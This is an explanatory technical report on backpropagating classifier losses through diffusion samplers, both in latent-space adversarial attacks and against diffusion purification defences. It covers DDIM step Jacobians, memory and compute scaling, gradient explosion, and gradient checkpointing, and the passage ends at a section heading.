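# Computing gradients through multistep diffusion samplers in adversarial attacks on image classifiers

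## What is being differentiated when a classifier's loss is sent back through a diffusion sampler?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixels and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that the network labels incorrectly but a person would still label correctly. To find one, attackers usually define a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the image. They use calculus to compute how the loss changes with each pixel, then adjust the pixel values to increase it.

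Diffusion models are the image generators behind systems such as Stable Diffusion. Some attackers use one to make the adversarial image, and some defenders use one to clean every incoming image before it reaches the classifier. In both cases, a few to several hundred network evaluations lie between what the attacker can change and the loss. The attacker differentiates through all of them with backpropagation, which applies the chain rule one operation at a time, working backwards from the loss.

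### Attacks with and without a pixel limit

Most research on adversarial examples limits how far each pixel may move. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack as a maximisation: given an image $x$ with true label $y$, find the perturbation inside an allowed set $S$ that makes the loss $L$ largest. $S$ is often a box in which no pixel value may change by more than a small $\varepsilon$, for instance 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one update:

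$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\right)$$

Each round moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel that has left the box to the box's edge. Because the update keeps only the signs, an error in the gradient's overall size does no harm, but a wrong sign moves that pixel the wrong way. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

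The pixel limit is partly a convenience, because the experimenter can assume that a small enough change preserves the true label. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) dropped the limit in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. In their example, an attacker could put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also manufacture a new one with a different font and size that people would still read as a stop sign. The paper defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image on which the classifier disagrees with human judgement. Song, Shu and colleagues searched the input space of an image generator for such images. One of their targets was a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes. Human raters judged that 88.8% of the generated images it misclassified still showed the intended digit. This result doesn't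 contradict the guarantee, which never covered images of this kind.

An attack without a pixel limit needs another way to measure how much the picture has changed. Plain pixel distance is a poor choice because blurring an image changes its appearance a great deal but produces a rather small squared pixel difference, as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) points out. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements of image similarity and found that distances between the internal activations of a trained classifier matched those judgements far better than older formulas did. Their measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), is lower when two images are more alike. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, summarises the calculation: the original and altered images are fed through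 the network, the activations of certain layers are scaled by learned weights, and the differences are averaged over the image and added up across layers. LPIPS does not check that the object in the altered picture still belongs to the same class.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker works without this access, building the image against a different network, the surrogate classifier, in the hope that it also fools the target. Transfer attacks are harder. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained for robustness on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under white-box PGD and more than 64% under transfer attacks.

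### What one denoising step computes

A diffusion model starts from a fixed recipe for ruining images. To bring a clean image $z_0$ to noise level $t$, mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The signal fraction $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 at low noise levels and falls towards 0 as $t$ grows, until almost nothing of the image is left. A network is trained to predict the noise in such mixtures, and $\epsilon(z_t, t)$ denotes its prediction. In most image generators the network also receives a text description, which this notation omits.

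A sampler uses those predictions to go the other way, from noise to image. The original one, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), takes about a thousand small steps and adds a little fresh noise at each. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also works with a sampler that adds no fresh noise. This is DDIM, and its output depends only on the starting state and the conditioning. A DDIM step first estimates the clean image by subtracting the predicted noise, then mixes that estimate with the same predicted noise at the next lower noise level:

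$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon(z_t,t)$$

(Song and colleagues write $\alpha_t$ for the quantity that most later papers call $\bar\alpha_t$.) Collecting terms gives a shorter form:

$$z_{t-1} = a_t z_t + b_t\,\epsilon(z_t,t)$$

$$a_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad b_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

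Suppose a step raises the signal fraction from 0.5 to 0.6. Then $a_t \approx 1.10$ and $b_t \approx -0.14$, so the step enlarges the current state slightly and subtracts a small multiple of the predicted noise. The only complicated part of the step is the deep network $\epsilon$, since the rest is two multiplications and an addition.

DDIM can step through a short list of the noise levels used in training, in which case $t-1$ means the next level on the list. Song and colleagues reported that it produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM. The user chooses how many steps the sampler takes, and this choice matters a good deal for attacks.

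Stable Diffusion and related models run these steps on a latent, a smaller grid of numbers that represents the image, rather than on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes this design, in which an encoder compresses the image into the latent. With a downsampling factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a latent of 64 by 64 positions. After the last denoising step, a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ converts the latent back into pixels in a single pass.

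Suppose the sampler starts from the latent $z_\tau$, takes $\tau$ steps to $z_0$ and decodes the image $x = \mathcal{D}(z_0)$. The chain rule then gives the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to the starting state:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_\tau} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{D}}{\partial z_0}\,\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\left(a_t I + b_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon(z_t,t)}{\partial z_t}\right)$$

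The full gradient is the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to the sampler's starting state. The weights of the denoising network, the decoder and the classifier stay frozen, unlike in training. Each sampling step adds a factor to the chain-rule product, and that factor contains the derivative of the entire denoising network at that step's $z_t$, so memory grows with the number of steps.

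### The sampler as the attacker's tool

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, begin with a real photograph and run Stable Diffusion's DDIM sampler in reverse for several steps. This procedure, DDIM inversion, yields a noisy latent from which ordinary denoising recovers something very close to the photograph. They then adjust that latent until the denoised picture fools a surrogate classifier. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, describe attacks of this family with a separate perturbation $\delta$, which they add to the latent. The derivative is the same in both versions, and so is the loop:

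1. Encode the clean image and take it to a noisy latent $z_\tau$.
2. Add the current perturbation $\delta$.
3. Run the $\tau$ denoising steps and decode the result.
4. Give the picture to the surrogate classifier and compute the loss.
5. Backpropagate from the loss to $\delta$, update $\delta$, and go back to step 2.

The noise level of the starting latent is a compromise. Chen and colleagues found that with too little inversion, the original image dominates and the attack has no room to change it, while with too much, the perturbation can badly distort the image. Pan and colleagues report that earlier attacks typically inverted a tenth of the schedule, which leaves five steps to differentiate on a 50-step schedule. Chen and colleagues also tried changing the text embedding instead of the latent, but the resulting images transferred poorly to other classifiers.

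Studies of these attacks report the attack success rate, the share of adversarial images that the target misclassifies, usually alongside LPIPS or a similar measure of visible change. Some attacks that use a diffusion model don't require backpropagation through the sampler. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of fifty papers, separates latent perturbation from guidance, which adjusts the image at each denoising step and can work without this backpropagation.

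### The sampler as part of the target

The second use of diffusion models is defense. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds Gaussian noise to every incoming image. It reaches a chosen noise level $t^*$ in one jump, using the mixing formula above, then denoises the result and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. Nie and colleagues proved that the statistical gap between clean and adversarial images can only shrink as noise increases, so enough noise hides the attacker's perturbation. Too much noise also hides the object in the picture, so the best $t^*$ is usually fairly small.

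An attacker on this system controls only the pixels that go in. Write the noising and denoising together as $P$ and the classifier as $f$. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, state the problem as finding an image $\tilde x$ near the original $x$ that makes the loss of $f(P(\tilde x))$ large:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L\left(f(P(\tilde x)), y\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, \tilde x) \le \varepsilon$$

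PGD applies directly, with the same pixel bound as before. The gradient passes from the loss back through the classifier, every denoising step and finally the noising formula, which only multiplies it by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}$. Kang and colleagues note that DiffPure runs a network of tens of layers at each of hundreds of sampling steps, so the gradient passes through thousands of layers. The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the defended system still classifies correctly. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

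DiffPure draws new random noise for every image, both when adding noise and when denoising. The same input can therefore get different labels on different runs, and a perturbation that works against one draw may fail against the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle. EOT optimises the average loss over random transformations and estimates its gradient by sampling new transformations at each update. The researchers used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

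When expectation over transformation (EOT) is used against a purifier, the random transformation is the purification run. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, average over 20 runs in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, so every PGD update involves 20 passes through the whole sampler. Once the noise draws in a run are fixed, the sampler is a deterministic function with an ordinary derivative. EOT accounts for the variation between runs but does not correct a derivative that is wrong within each run.

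Chen and colleagues called their latent-space attack DiffAttack, and in the same year Kang and colleagues gave that name to an unrelated attack on purification defences. This report calls them "latent DiffAttack" and "purification DiffAttack". Pan and colleagues list the latent one among their baselines as DiffAttack, while Du and colleagues use the name for the purification one.

### Which gradient counts as correct

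In an attack on a purification defence, the defender has already fixed the number of steps, the noise schedule, the denoising network and the classifier. For a given set of noise draws, $f(P(\tilde x))$ is therefore a single function with a single derivative. The attacker can follow a different direction, and an image that fools the defence counts however the attacker found it. But if the attack fails, robust accuracy alone doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the gradient was wrong. Du and colleagues argue for full gradients because approximate ones can weaken the attack and so overstate the defence's robustness. They add that several earlier defences that looked robust failed once attackers had correct gradients.

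An attacker who uses the sampler only as a tool for making images can choose which sampler to differentiate. A 5-step and a 50-step DDIM run are different functions, and the full gradient of each is correct for its own sampler. A gradient is approximate here only if it differs from the derivative of the sampler that made the image. Because the target classifier receives only the finished image, the attacker can switch to a sampler that takes less compute or memory to differentiate, and judge the change by success rate and image quality.

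In a transfer attack, even the full gradient is the gradient of the surrogate classifier's loss, not the target's. Pan and colleagues attribute the weak transfer of older pixel-based attacks to overfitting on the surrogate. More exact differentiation makes the attack better at fooling the surrogate, but only an experiment can show whether it also helps against the target.

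## Why do memory and computing time grow with the number of steps?

Each factor in the gradient's chain-rule product is a Jacobian, a matrix holding the derivative of every number that leaves a denoising step with respect to every number that enters it:

$$J_t = \frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t} = a_t I + b_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon(z_t,t)}{\partial z_t}$$

No attack writes this matrix out. A Stable Diffusion latent for a 512-pixel image holds 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so a single Jacobian would have about 268 million entries. Backpropagation instead carries a row vector $g_t$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_t$, and multiplies it by one Jacobian at a time, starting from the finished image:

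$$g_t = g_{t-1}J_t = a_t\,g_{t-1} + b_t\,g_{t-1}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon(z_t,t)}{\partial z_t}$$

The $a_t$ term only rescales the vector, but the $b_t$ term requires a backward pass through the whole denoising network, which uses almost all of the memory and time.

### What backpropagation has to keep

The backward pass uses values computed in the forward pass. For example, if a layer computes $y = \phi(Wx)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function applied to each entry, its derivative contains $\phi'(Wx)$, so the software must keep $Wx$ until the backward pass uses it. Freezing the weights saves a little memory, because the backward pass through a purely linear layer then needs only $W$. It still needs stored values for nonlinearities, normalisation layers and attention layers (which multiply computed quantities together). The memory that holds these values is called activation memory.

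The denoising network uses the same weights at every step, so the GPU stores only one copy of them. The activations differ between steps because the input $z_t$ changes, so the GPU stores a separate set for each step until the backward pass uses it. The backward pass goes through the steps in reverse order, so the activations from the noisiest step, which runs first in the forward pass, stay in memory until the gradients for all the other steps have been computed. Memory use peaks at the end of the forward pass, when the GPU holds all $\tau$ sets of activations.

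*You Only Look One Step* (2025) compares the sampler to a recurrent neural network. Such a network repeatedly applies the same weights to its own output, and training it requires the same kind of long backward pass. *Learning Fast Samplers for Diffusion Models by Differentiating Through Sample Quality* (2022) notes that memory use grows linearly with the number of steps and quickly becomes unfeasible for networks of the usual size.

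### How many gigabytes per step

*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) uses a diffusion model to design adversarial patches, pictures that someone can print on a T-shirt so that an object detector fails to find the wearer. The appendix to *Diffusion to Confusion* estimates what ordinary backpropagation would need with Stable Diffusion in half precision (two bytes per number). For $N$ denoising steps it comes to

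$$\text{memory} \approx 4.1N + 6.2 \text{ GB}$$

The constant covers the memory for the decoder and the detector loss, which in this set-up is computed on 16 scenes at once. Each extra step adds 4.1 GB.

| Denoising steps | Estimated memory (GB) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 47.2 |
| 20 | 88.2 |
| 50 | 211.2 |

The researchers worked on an RTX 3090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory. That is enough for four steps but not five, which agrees with their needing a memory-saving method to generate patches with five steps. A 50-step run, a common setting for making pictures, would need the memory of almost nine such cards to compute the gradient of one patch.

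Memory use is of the same order in other set-ups. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) aims to alter photographs so that they still disrupt a model fine-tuned on them after purification. The purifier works directly on pixels, at 256 by 256, and the model takes up 2 GB. Tracking the gradient through five denoising steps and the loss raised memory use to as much as 25 GB, an increase of roughly 4 to 5 GB per step.

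Memory is still a problem with small images when the attacker processes many of them together. Kang and colleagues measured direct backpropagation on CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixel images, in batches of 16 on a 48 GB RTX A6000. Memory use rose linearly with the number of steps, and the method did not reach 30 steps. (The earlier work that used this method had considered only short chains, such as 14 steps.) A smaller batch would allow more steps on the same card, but the attacker would then have to run more batches.

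Memory therefore seems to grow linearly with the number of steps, but the amount added per step depends on the set-up. Pan and colleagues report a peak of 37.9 GB for their latent-space attack without its memory-saving sampler. At their default of 20 steps, that is at most 1.9 GB per step, less than half the patch estimate. Much of the difference is probably due to image size. Their 224-by-224-pixel images give a latent of 28 by 28 positions, about a fifth as many as a 512-by-512-pixel image gives.

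Guidance can push the slope the other way. Text-to-image models usually run with classifier-free guidance, in which the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the text prompt $c$ and once with an empty one. Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization*, backpropagate through a sampler of this kind to design laser pulses and schedule data-centre work. They combine the two predictions as

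$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing,t) + w\left(\epsilon(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right)$$

Classifier-free guidance calls the denoising network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. Ordinary backpropagation must keep the activations of both calls, so guidance roughly doubles the memory per step. When the guidance scale $w$ is 1, the empty-prompt prediction cancels out, and one call is enough.

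### Counting the network evaluations

Time grows with the number of steps too, but for a different reason, and a larger card does not cure it. An attack repeats the whole sampler at every update, and for every EOT sample within an update. The number of forward evaluations of the denoising network per image (or per batch) is therefore

$$E = K \times M \times N \times c$$

where $K$ is the number of attack iterations, $M$ the number of EOT samples (1 if the sampler has no randomness), $N$ the number of denoising steps and $c$ the number of network calls per step.

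Each evaluation also needs a backward pass. By the usual rule of thumb from training, a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, which makes the total about $3E$. Half of the backward computation produces gradients for the weights. An attack doesn't need these, so software that skips them can bring the total nearer to $2E$.

A 100-iteration PGD attack might use 20 EOT samples, as Du and colleagues do, against a purifier with 100 denoising steps, the length Kang and colleagues chose for DDPM purification on CIFAR-10. With one network call per step, $E$ = 100 × 20 × 100 × 1 = 200,000. At the training rate, attacking one image takes as much computation as 600,000 forward passes. The latent-space attack by Pan and colleagues needs far fewer network calls. It uses 20 iterations and 20 steps, and its two-branch sampler calls the network twice per step, so $E$ = 20 ×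 1 × 20 × 2 = 800. These counts don't convert directly into seconds, because a CIFAR-10 network is much smaller than Stable Diffusion's and measured times also depend on the hardware.

The factors also differ in how well they can be parallelized. EOT samples are independent, so an attacker with enough memory can run all 20 at once. If memory is short, the attacker can run them one by one and add up the gradients. Denoising steps and attack iterations have to run in order, because each needs the output of the one before. The example above therefore requires at least 100 × 100 = 10,000 sequential network evaluations, each with its backward pass, however many GPUs the attacker has.

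Most memory workarounds leave this count unchanged or increase it. The simplest is to store the states between steps and recompute the activations when the backward pass needs them. A 16,384-number latent takes only 32 kilobytes in half precision, compared with an estimated 4.1 GB for the activations of a step, but recomputing the activations requires more forward passes. *You Only Look One Step* criticizes adjoint methods and reversible networks for the same reason, since they also save memory but add computation. Yang and colleagues add that the adjoint method does not improve how the running time scales, and Du and colleagues still describe their attacks as computationally demanding after solving the memory problem. To reduce the time substantially, an attacker has to lower one of the factors in $E$ or avoid the network's backward pass, for instance by differentiating a shorter chain.

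The patch attack in *Diffusion to Confusion* shows one way to do this without approximation. A single patch has to work in many scenes. The revised program generates the patch once, sums the detector's gradients with respect to the patch over the whole dataset, and backpropagates the sum through the sampler, rather than running the sampler and its backward pass for every batch of scenes. Backpropagation is linear in the vector it carries, so the result equals the sum of the separate gradients as long as the starting latent stays fixed. This change let the program process about 30 times as many scenes per second. The same method should work for an attack that tests one generated image on several surrogate classifiers. It does not help with EOT against a purifier, because every sample takes a different path through the sampler.

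### How large the linear path makes the gradient

In a long chain, the gradient might also grow or shrink so much on its way back that it becomes useless. Kang and colleagues call such exploding or vanishing gradients a main obstacle to attacking purification defences, and attribute the risk to the depth of the computation. To counter it, they add a loss at intermediate steps that pushes the denoising states away from the noised states at the same noise levels.

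Depth alone is a weak reason to expect trouble, because the $a_t$ term gives the gradient a route around the network at every step. The size of that route has an exact formula. Each $a_t$ is a ratio of neighbouring signal levels, so the product collapses:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} a_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_0}{\bar\alpha_1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_1}{\bar\alpha_2}}\cdots\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{\tau-1}}{\bar\alpha_\tau}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}}$$

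since $\bar\alpha_0 = 1$. The linear path therefore amplifies gradients on their way back to noisy states, and the amplification depends on how noisy the starting state is. The number of steps has dropped out: 5 steps and 50 steps from the same noise level give the same factor.

On Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the amplification factor is about 1.06 for an attack that starts a tenth of the way up the schedule, 1.5 for one that starts two fifths of the way up (20 steps out of 50), and 15 for one that starts at the top. The factor reaches about 157 on the original DDPM schedule, which ends with a much smaller signal fraction. In a purification defence the amplification disappears, because the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}$ from the noising formula cancels the $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}$ from the denoising steps.

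In *ADT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2025) use this product to argue that gradients explode. They fine-tune image generators by running the sampler during training and backpropagating a loss on the finished image to the network's weights. They start from DRTune, an earlier method that treats the network's input at each step as a constant. This removes the $b_t$ term from the gradient between states and leaves only the linear path, so the gradient at step $t$ is exactly $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ times the gradient at the finished image. They plot this factor for a 50-step DDIM sampler and find that it rises steeply towards the noisy end.

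The fix is to replace every $a_t$ in the backward pass with 1. In an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, going back to DRTune's version worsened the FID score (a distance between the sets of generated and real images, where lower is better) from 19.84 to 21.92. The amplification seems to matter in this setting, where each step contributes its own update to shared weights and the noisiest steps would outweigh the rest without the fix.

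### Whether the full gradient explodes

The full gradient keeps the network terms, and $b_t$ is negative, so those terms can pull against the linear ones. A simple case with an exact answer shows how strongly. Suppose the clean data were independent standard normal numbers. The noisy states would then also have variance 1 at every noise level, and the best possible noise prediction would be $\epsilon(z_t,t) = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z_t$. Putting its derivative into the Jacobian gives the same multiplier in every direction:

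$$J_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}\,\bar\alpha_t} + \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

This factor never exceeds 1. For the step from 0.5 to 0.6, the linear part is about 1.10, the network part is about −0.10, and the total is 0.995. Starting from nearly pure noise, the linear path alone would amplify the gradient enormously, but the full gradient shrinks slightly. Adding steps brings the total factor closer to 1. If the steps are evenly spaced in the angle whose cosine is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, the total factor from pure noise is 0.78 with 5 steps and 0.98 with 50.

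This proves that the linear path can explode without the full gradient exploding, so a claim about full gradients doesn't follow from Shen and colleagues' formula. It doesn't prove that the gradient through Stable Diffusion stays small, because real images are not normal random numbers. If every training image were identical, a perfect sampler would turn any starting state into that image, and the gradient would vanish. If a starting state lay on the border between two very different pictures, a tiny change would decide which one came out, and the gradient would be huge. With a trained sampler, the gradient can plausibly vanish in some directions while being huge in others.

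A small average error in the network also does not guarantee that the cancellation works. *Score Accuracy Along the Forward Diffusion Does Not Certify Numerical Stability* (2026) constructs small networks for 8-by-8 images that predict accurately on the noisy states a sampler normally visits and follow the correct path closely in ordinary runs. When started far from that path, the same networks amplify the deviation. One inaccurate update moves the state further away, where training constrains the next prediction even less. These networks were designed to behave this way, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does. This matters for attacks because an attacker deliberately pushes states away from the region covered by the training data.

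The best direct test of the depth explanation is *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026), which backpropagates through a diffusion sampler for a different problem, tuning probabilities over discrete categories. Gradients became unstable with more steps, but the paper's measurements over batches of 500 samples were evidence against the explanation that a longer chain behaves like a deeper network. Adding steps greatly increased the spread of the gradients when the last step began very close to zero noise, where the sampler's output changes abruptly, but made hardly any difference when the last step began at a higher noise level.

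Reports from attacks on image models conflict about how gradients behave over many steps. Pan and colleagues say that earlier attacks started from lightly noised latents to avoid gradient explosion. The appendix to *Diffusion to Confusion* reports that starting above 70% of the noise schedule made gradients vanish and prolonged training, so the researchers settled on 40 to 60%. Its plots track detection scores and image similarity, and too much randomness in the image could produce the same pattern. Pan and colleagues tried 24 steps instead of 20 but rejected the longer chain because it changed the images too visibly. In attacks on purification defenses, Du and colleagues backpropagated the ordinary classification loss through every step, without Kang and colleagues' intermediate loss, and obtained a stronger attack. They also fixed implementation faults, so the comparison does not isolate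 the effect of the loss, but the result would be hard to explain if the many steps had made the gradient useless.

An attacker can check a particular sampler by recording the length of $g_t$ at each step of the backward pass, which adds almost no overhead. Scaling the whole gradient uniformly does not harm PGD, which keeps only the signs, and barely affects the attack by Pan and colleagues, which divides each gradient by its total size before adding it to a running average. In half precision, however, a change in scale can cause errors, because numbers below about 0.00000003 round to zero and numbers above 65,504 overflow. Multiplying the loss by a suitable constant before the backward pass usually avoids both problems. Rescaling does not help when the sampler amplifies some directions and suppresses others, because the amplified directions then determine most of the signs.

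## How does gradient checkpointing give the full gradient with little memory?

The result of a denoising step depends only on its input state, the noise level and any random noise the step adds. An attacker who keeps these can discard the step's activations and recompute them during the backward pass. Gradient checkpointing does this for every step of the sampler. It gives the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation because it applies the same chain rule to the same numbers, but the GPU holds at most one step's activations at a time.

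### The algorithm

The program first runs the whole sampler with gradient tracking off, so the software builds no graph (the record of operations that backpropagation follows) and discards each layer's activations once later layers have used them. The program saves the state that enters each step, and the step's noise if the sampler is random.

It then switches tracking on, passes the finished image through the classifier, and backpropagates from the loss to the sampler's output. From there it works back through the steps, rebuilding them one at a time:

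```
# 1. Run the sampler without a graph
z = starting state
for t = N, N-1, ..., 1:
    noise[t] = draw_noise()          # not needed for DDIM
    state[t] = z
    z = step(z, t, noise[t])

# 2. Backpropagate from the loss to the finished state
turn tracking on for z
L = loss(classifier(decode(z)), y)
g = dL/dz
free the graph

# 3. Rebuild one step at a time, in reverse order
for t = 1, 2, ..., N:
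    z = state[t], with tracking on
    z_next = step(z, t, noise[t])    # builds a graph for this step only
    s = sum(z_next * g)              # g counts as a constant
    g = ds/dz
    free the graph

return g
```

The line that computes `s` is there because backpropagation starts from a single number, while a denoising step returns thousands. Weighting each output by its incoming gradient and adding up the results gives

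$$s_t = \sum_i g_{t-1,i}\,z_{t-1,i}, \qquad \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial z_t} = g_{t-1}J_t = g_t$$

This is the same vector-Jacobian product that ordinary backpropagation computes. Kang and colleagues use this technique in their attack on purification defences, as do Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) in *DiffBreak*, a toolkit for testing such defences. In an attack on a purifier, multiplying the gradient with respect to the noised image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}$ gives the gradient with respect to the input pixels.

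Checkpointing works just as well when the attacker uses the sampler. The same recursion appears in *DIA* (2025), with one product for each DDIM step and one for the autoencoder that links latents to pixels. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) searched Stable Diffusion for images on which two classifiers disagree. They used checkpointing because the whole sampling process did not fit in GPU memory. They optimized the starting latent and a separate text conditioning for each step. The loop can compute the conditioning gradients as it goes, since the graph of each rebuilt step includes that step's conditioning. One search produced images of spoons on wooden tables, which a classifier based on the image-text model CLIP labelled "wooden spoon".

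### What "constant memory" means

A Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 numbers. Each takes four bytes in 32-bit precision, so one stored state takes about 66 kB and 50 states take about 3.3 MB. Storing the noise as well would double that. Kassis and colleagues avoid most of the extra storage by keeping only the random number generator's seed and regenerating the noise when they need it.

If $A$ is the activation memory of one step and $s$ the size of a stored state, the two methods need roughly

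$$\text{ordinary: } N A \qquad\qquad \text{checkpointing: } A + N s$$

The list of stored states grows with the number of steps, but Kang and colleagues ignore this growth because it is small, and Du and colleagues describe checkpointing's memory use as constant. At the 4.1 GB per step estimated in *Diffusion to Confusion*, the list would need more than 60,000 states to take up as much memory as one step's activations. Du and colleagues also move the stored states to the computer's main memory, so the list takes no space on the GPU.

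Checkpointing at every step does not reduce $A$ or the memory for the decoder and the classifier. By the same estimate, a 50-step run needs 211.2 GB with ordinary backpropagation. With checkpointing, the peak should be no more than about 10.3 GB, the estimate for a single step. This fits on a 24 GB consumer card but not on an 8 GB one.

Kang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements, in batches of 16 images, compare the two methods:

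| Denoising steps | Ordinary memory (MB) | Checkpointed memory (MB) | Ordinary time (s) | Checkpointed time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14,491 | 2,773 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 23,735 | 2,731 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 32,905 | 2,805 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 38,771 | 2,819 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 30 | did not fit | 2,884 | – | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | did not fit | 3,941 | – | 85.81 |

Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 1,000 added about 1.2 GB of memory. Kang and colleagues store two lists of states, one for noising and one for denoising, which in 32-bit precision would account for about a third of the increase. Stored noise and memory that the software reserves but doesn't use may explain some of the rest.

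The attacker can use the saved memory for more EOT samples. Kassis and colleagues process the purification runs for one image as a batch. Their 40 GB card could fit at most 128 copies of a CIFAR-10 image or 8 copies of an image from ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. On CIFAR-10, computing a gradient took about 17 seconds with 1 or 10 copies and about 53 seconds with 128.

The extra copies reduce the noise that remains in the averaged gradient even when each copy's gradient is exact. For each number of copies, Kassis and colleagues computed 20 separate EOT gradients for the same image and measured how much they varied. The variation kept falling up to about 64 copies, while earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20.

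### Choosing the length of a segment

Checkpointing comes from research on automatic differentiation, the computation of derivatives by software. Tianqi Chen, Xu and colleagues adapted it to the training of deep networks in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016). Their scheme divides a network of $n$ layers into segments of $k$ layers, keeps only the states at the boundaries between segments, and rebuilds one whole segment at a time during the backward pass. If a boundary state takes as much memory as a layer's activations, the total is proportional to

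$$\frac{n}{k} + k$$

This is smallest when $k = \sqrt{n}$, which gives $2\sqrt{n}$. A network of 100 layers then needs 20 units of memory instead of 100.

The square-root rule doesn't carry over to diffusion samplers, because the state between two denoising steps is tiny compared with the activations inside a step. With $k$ steps per segment, the memory is $(N/k)\,s + kA$, and the best segment length is

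$$k = \sqrt{\frac{N s}{A}}$$

For 50 steps, with 66 kB per state and 4.1 GB of activations per step, the formula gives a segment length of about 0.03 steps. If the cuts fall between steps, a segment can't be shorter than one step, so the attacker should store every state. The same holds for 1,000 steps, where the formula gives 0.13.

Kang and colleagues call their algorithm "segment-wise forwarding-backwarding", where each segment is a single step. They say they were the first to use such memory-efficient backpropagation against purification defences. If even one step does not fit in GPU memory, the attacker can also checkpoint inside the denoising network, storing the inputs of its main blocks and recomputing the activations one block at a time. This usually requires a third forward pass through the network.

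Du and colleagues deny that purification DiffAttack, Kang and colleagues' attack, uses the full gradient. They argue, among other objections, that for purifiers built on DDPM, the extra loss Kang and colleagues add at intermediate steps makes the gradient approximate. That seems wrong as a general argument, because adding a loss changes what the attacker maximises, but the chain rule can still give the exact gradient of the new total. In the code excerpt that Du and colleagues print for this case, Kang and colleagues multiply the incoming gradient by the exact derivative of the noising formula.

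Their other objection is stronger. DiffPure describes denoising as a stochastic differential equation, a continuous-time process with random noise. Du and colleagues report that, against this defence, the attack computes its gradient with the adjoint method instead of checkpointing, and Kassis and colleagues report the same. The memory measurements above therefore don't show that every published result of purification DiffAttack comes from a checkpointed gradient.

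### The cost in time

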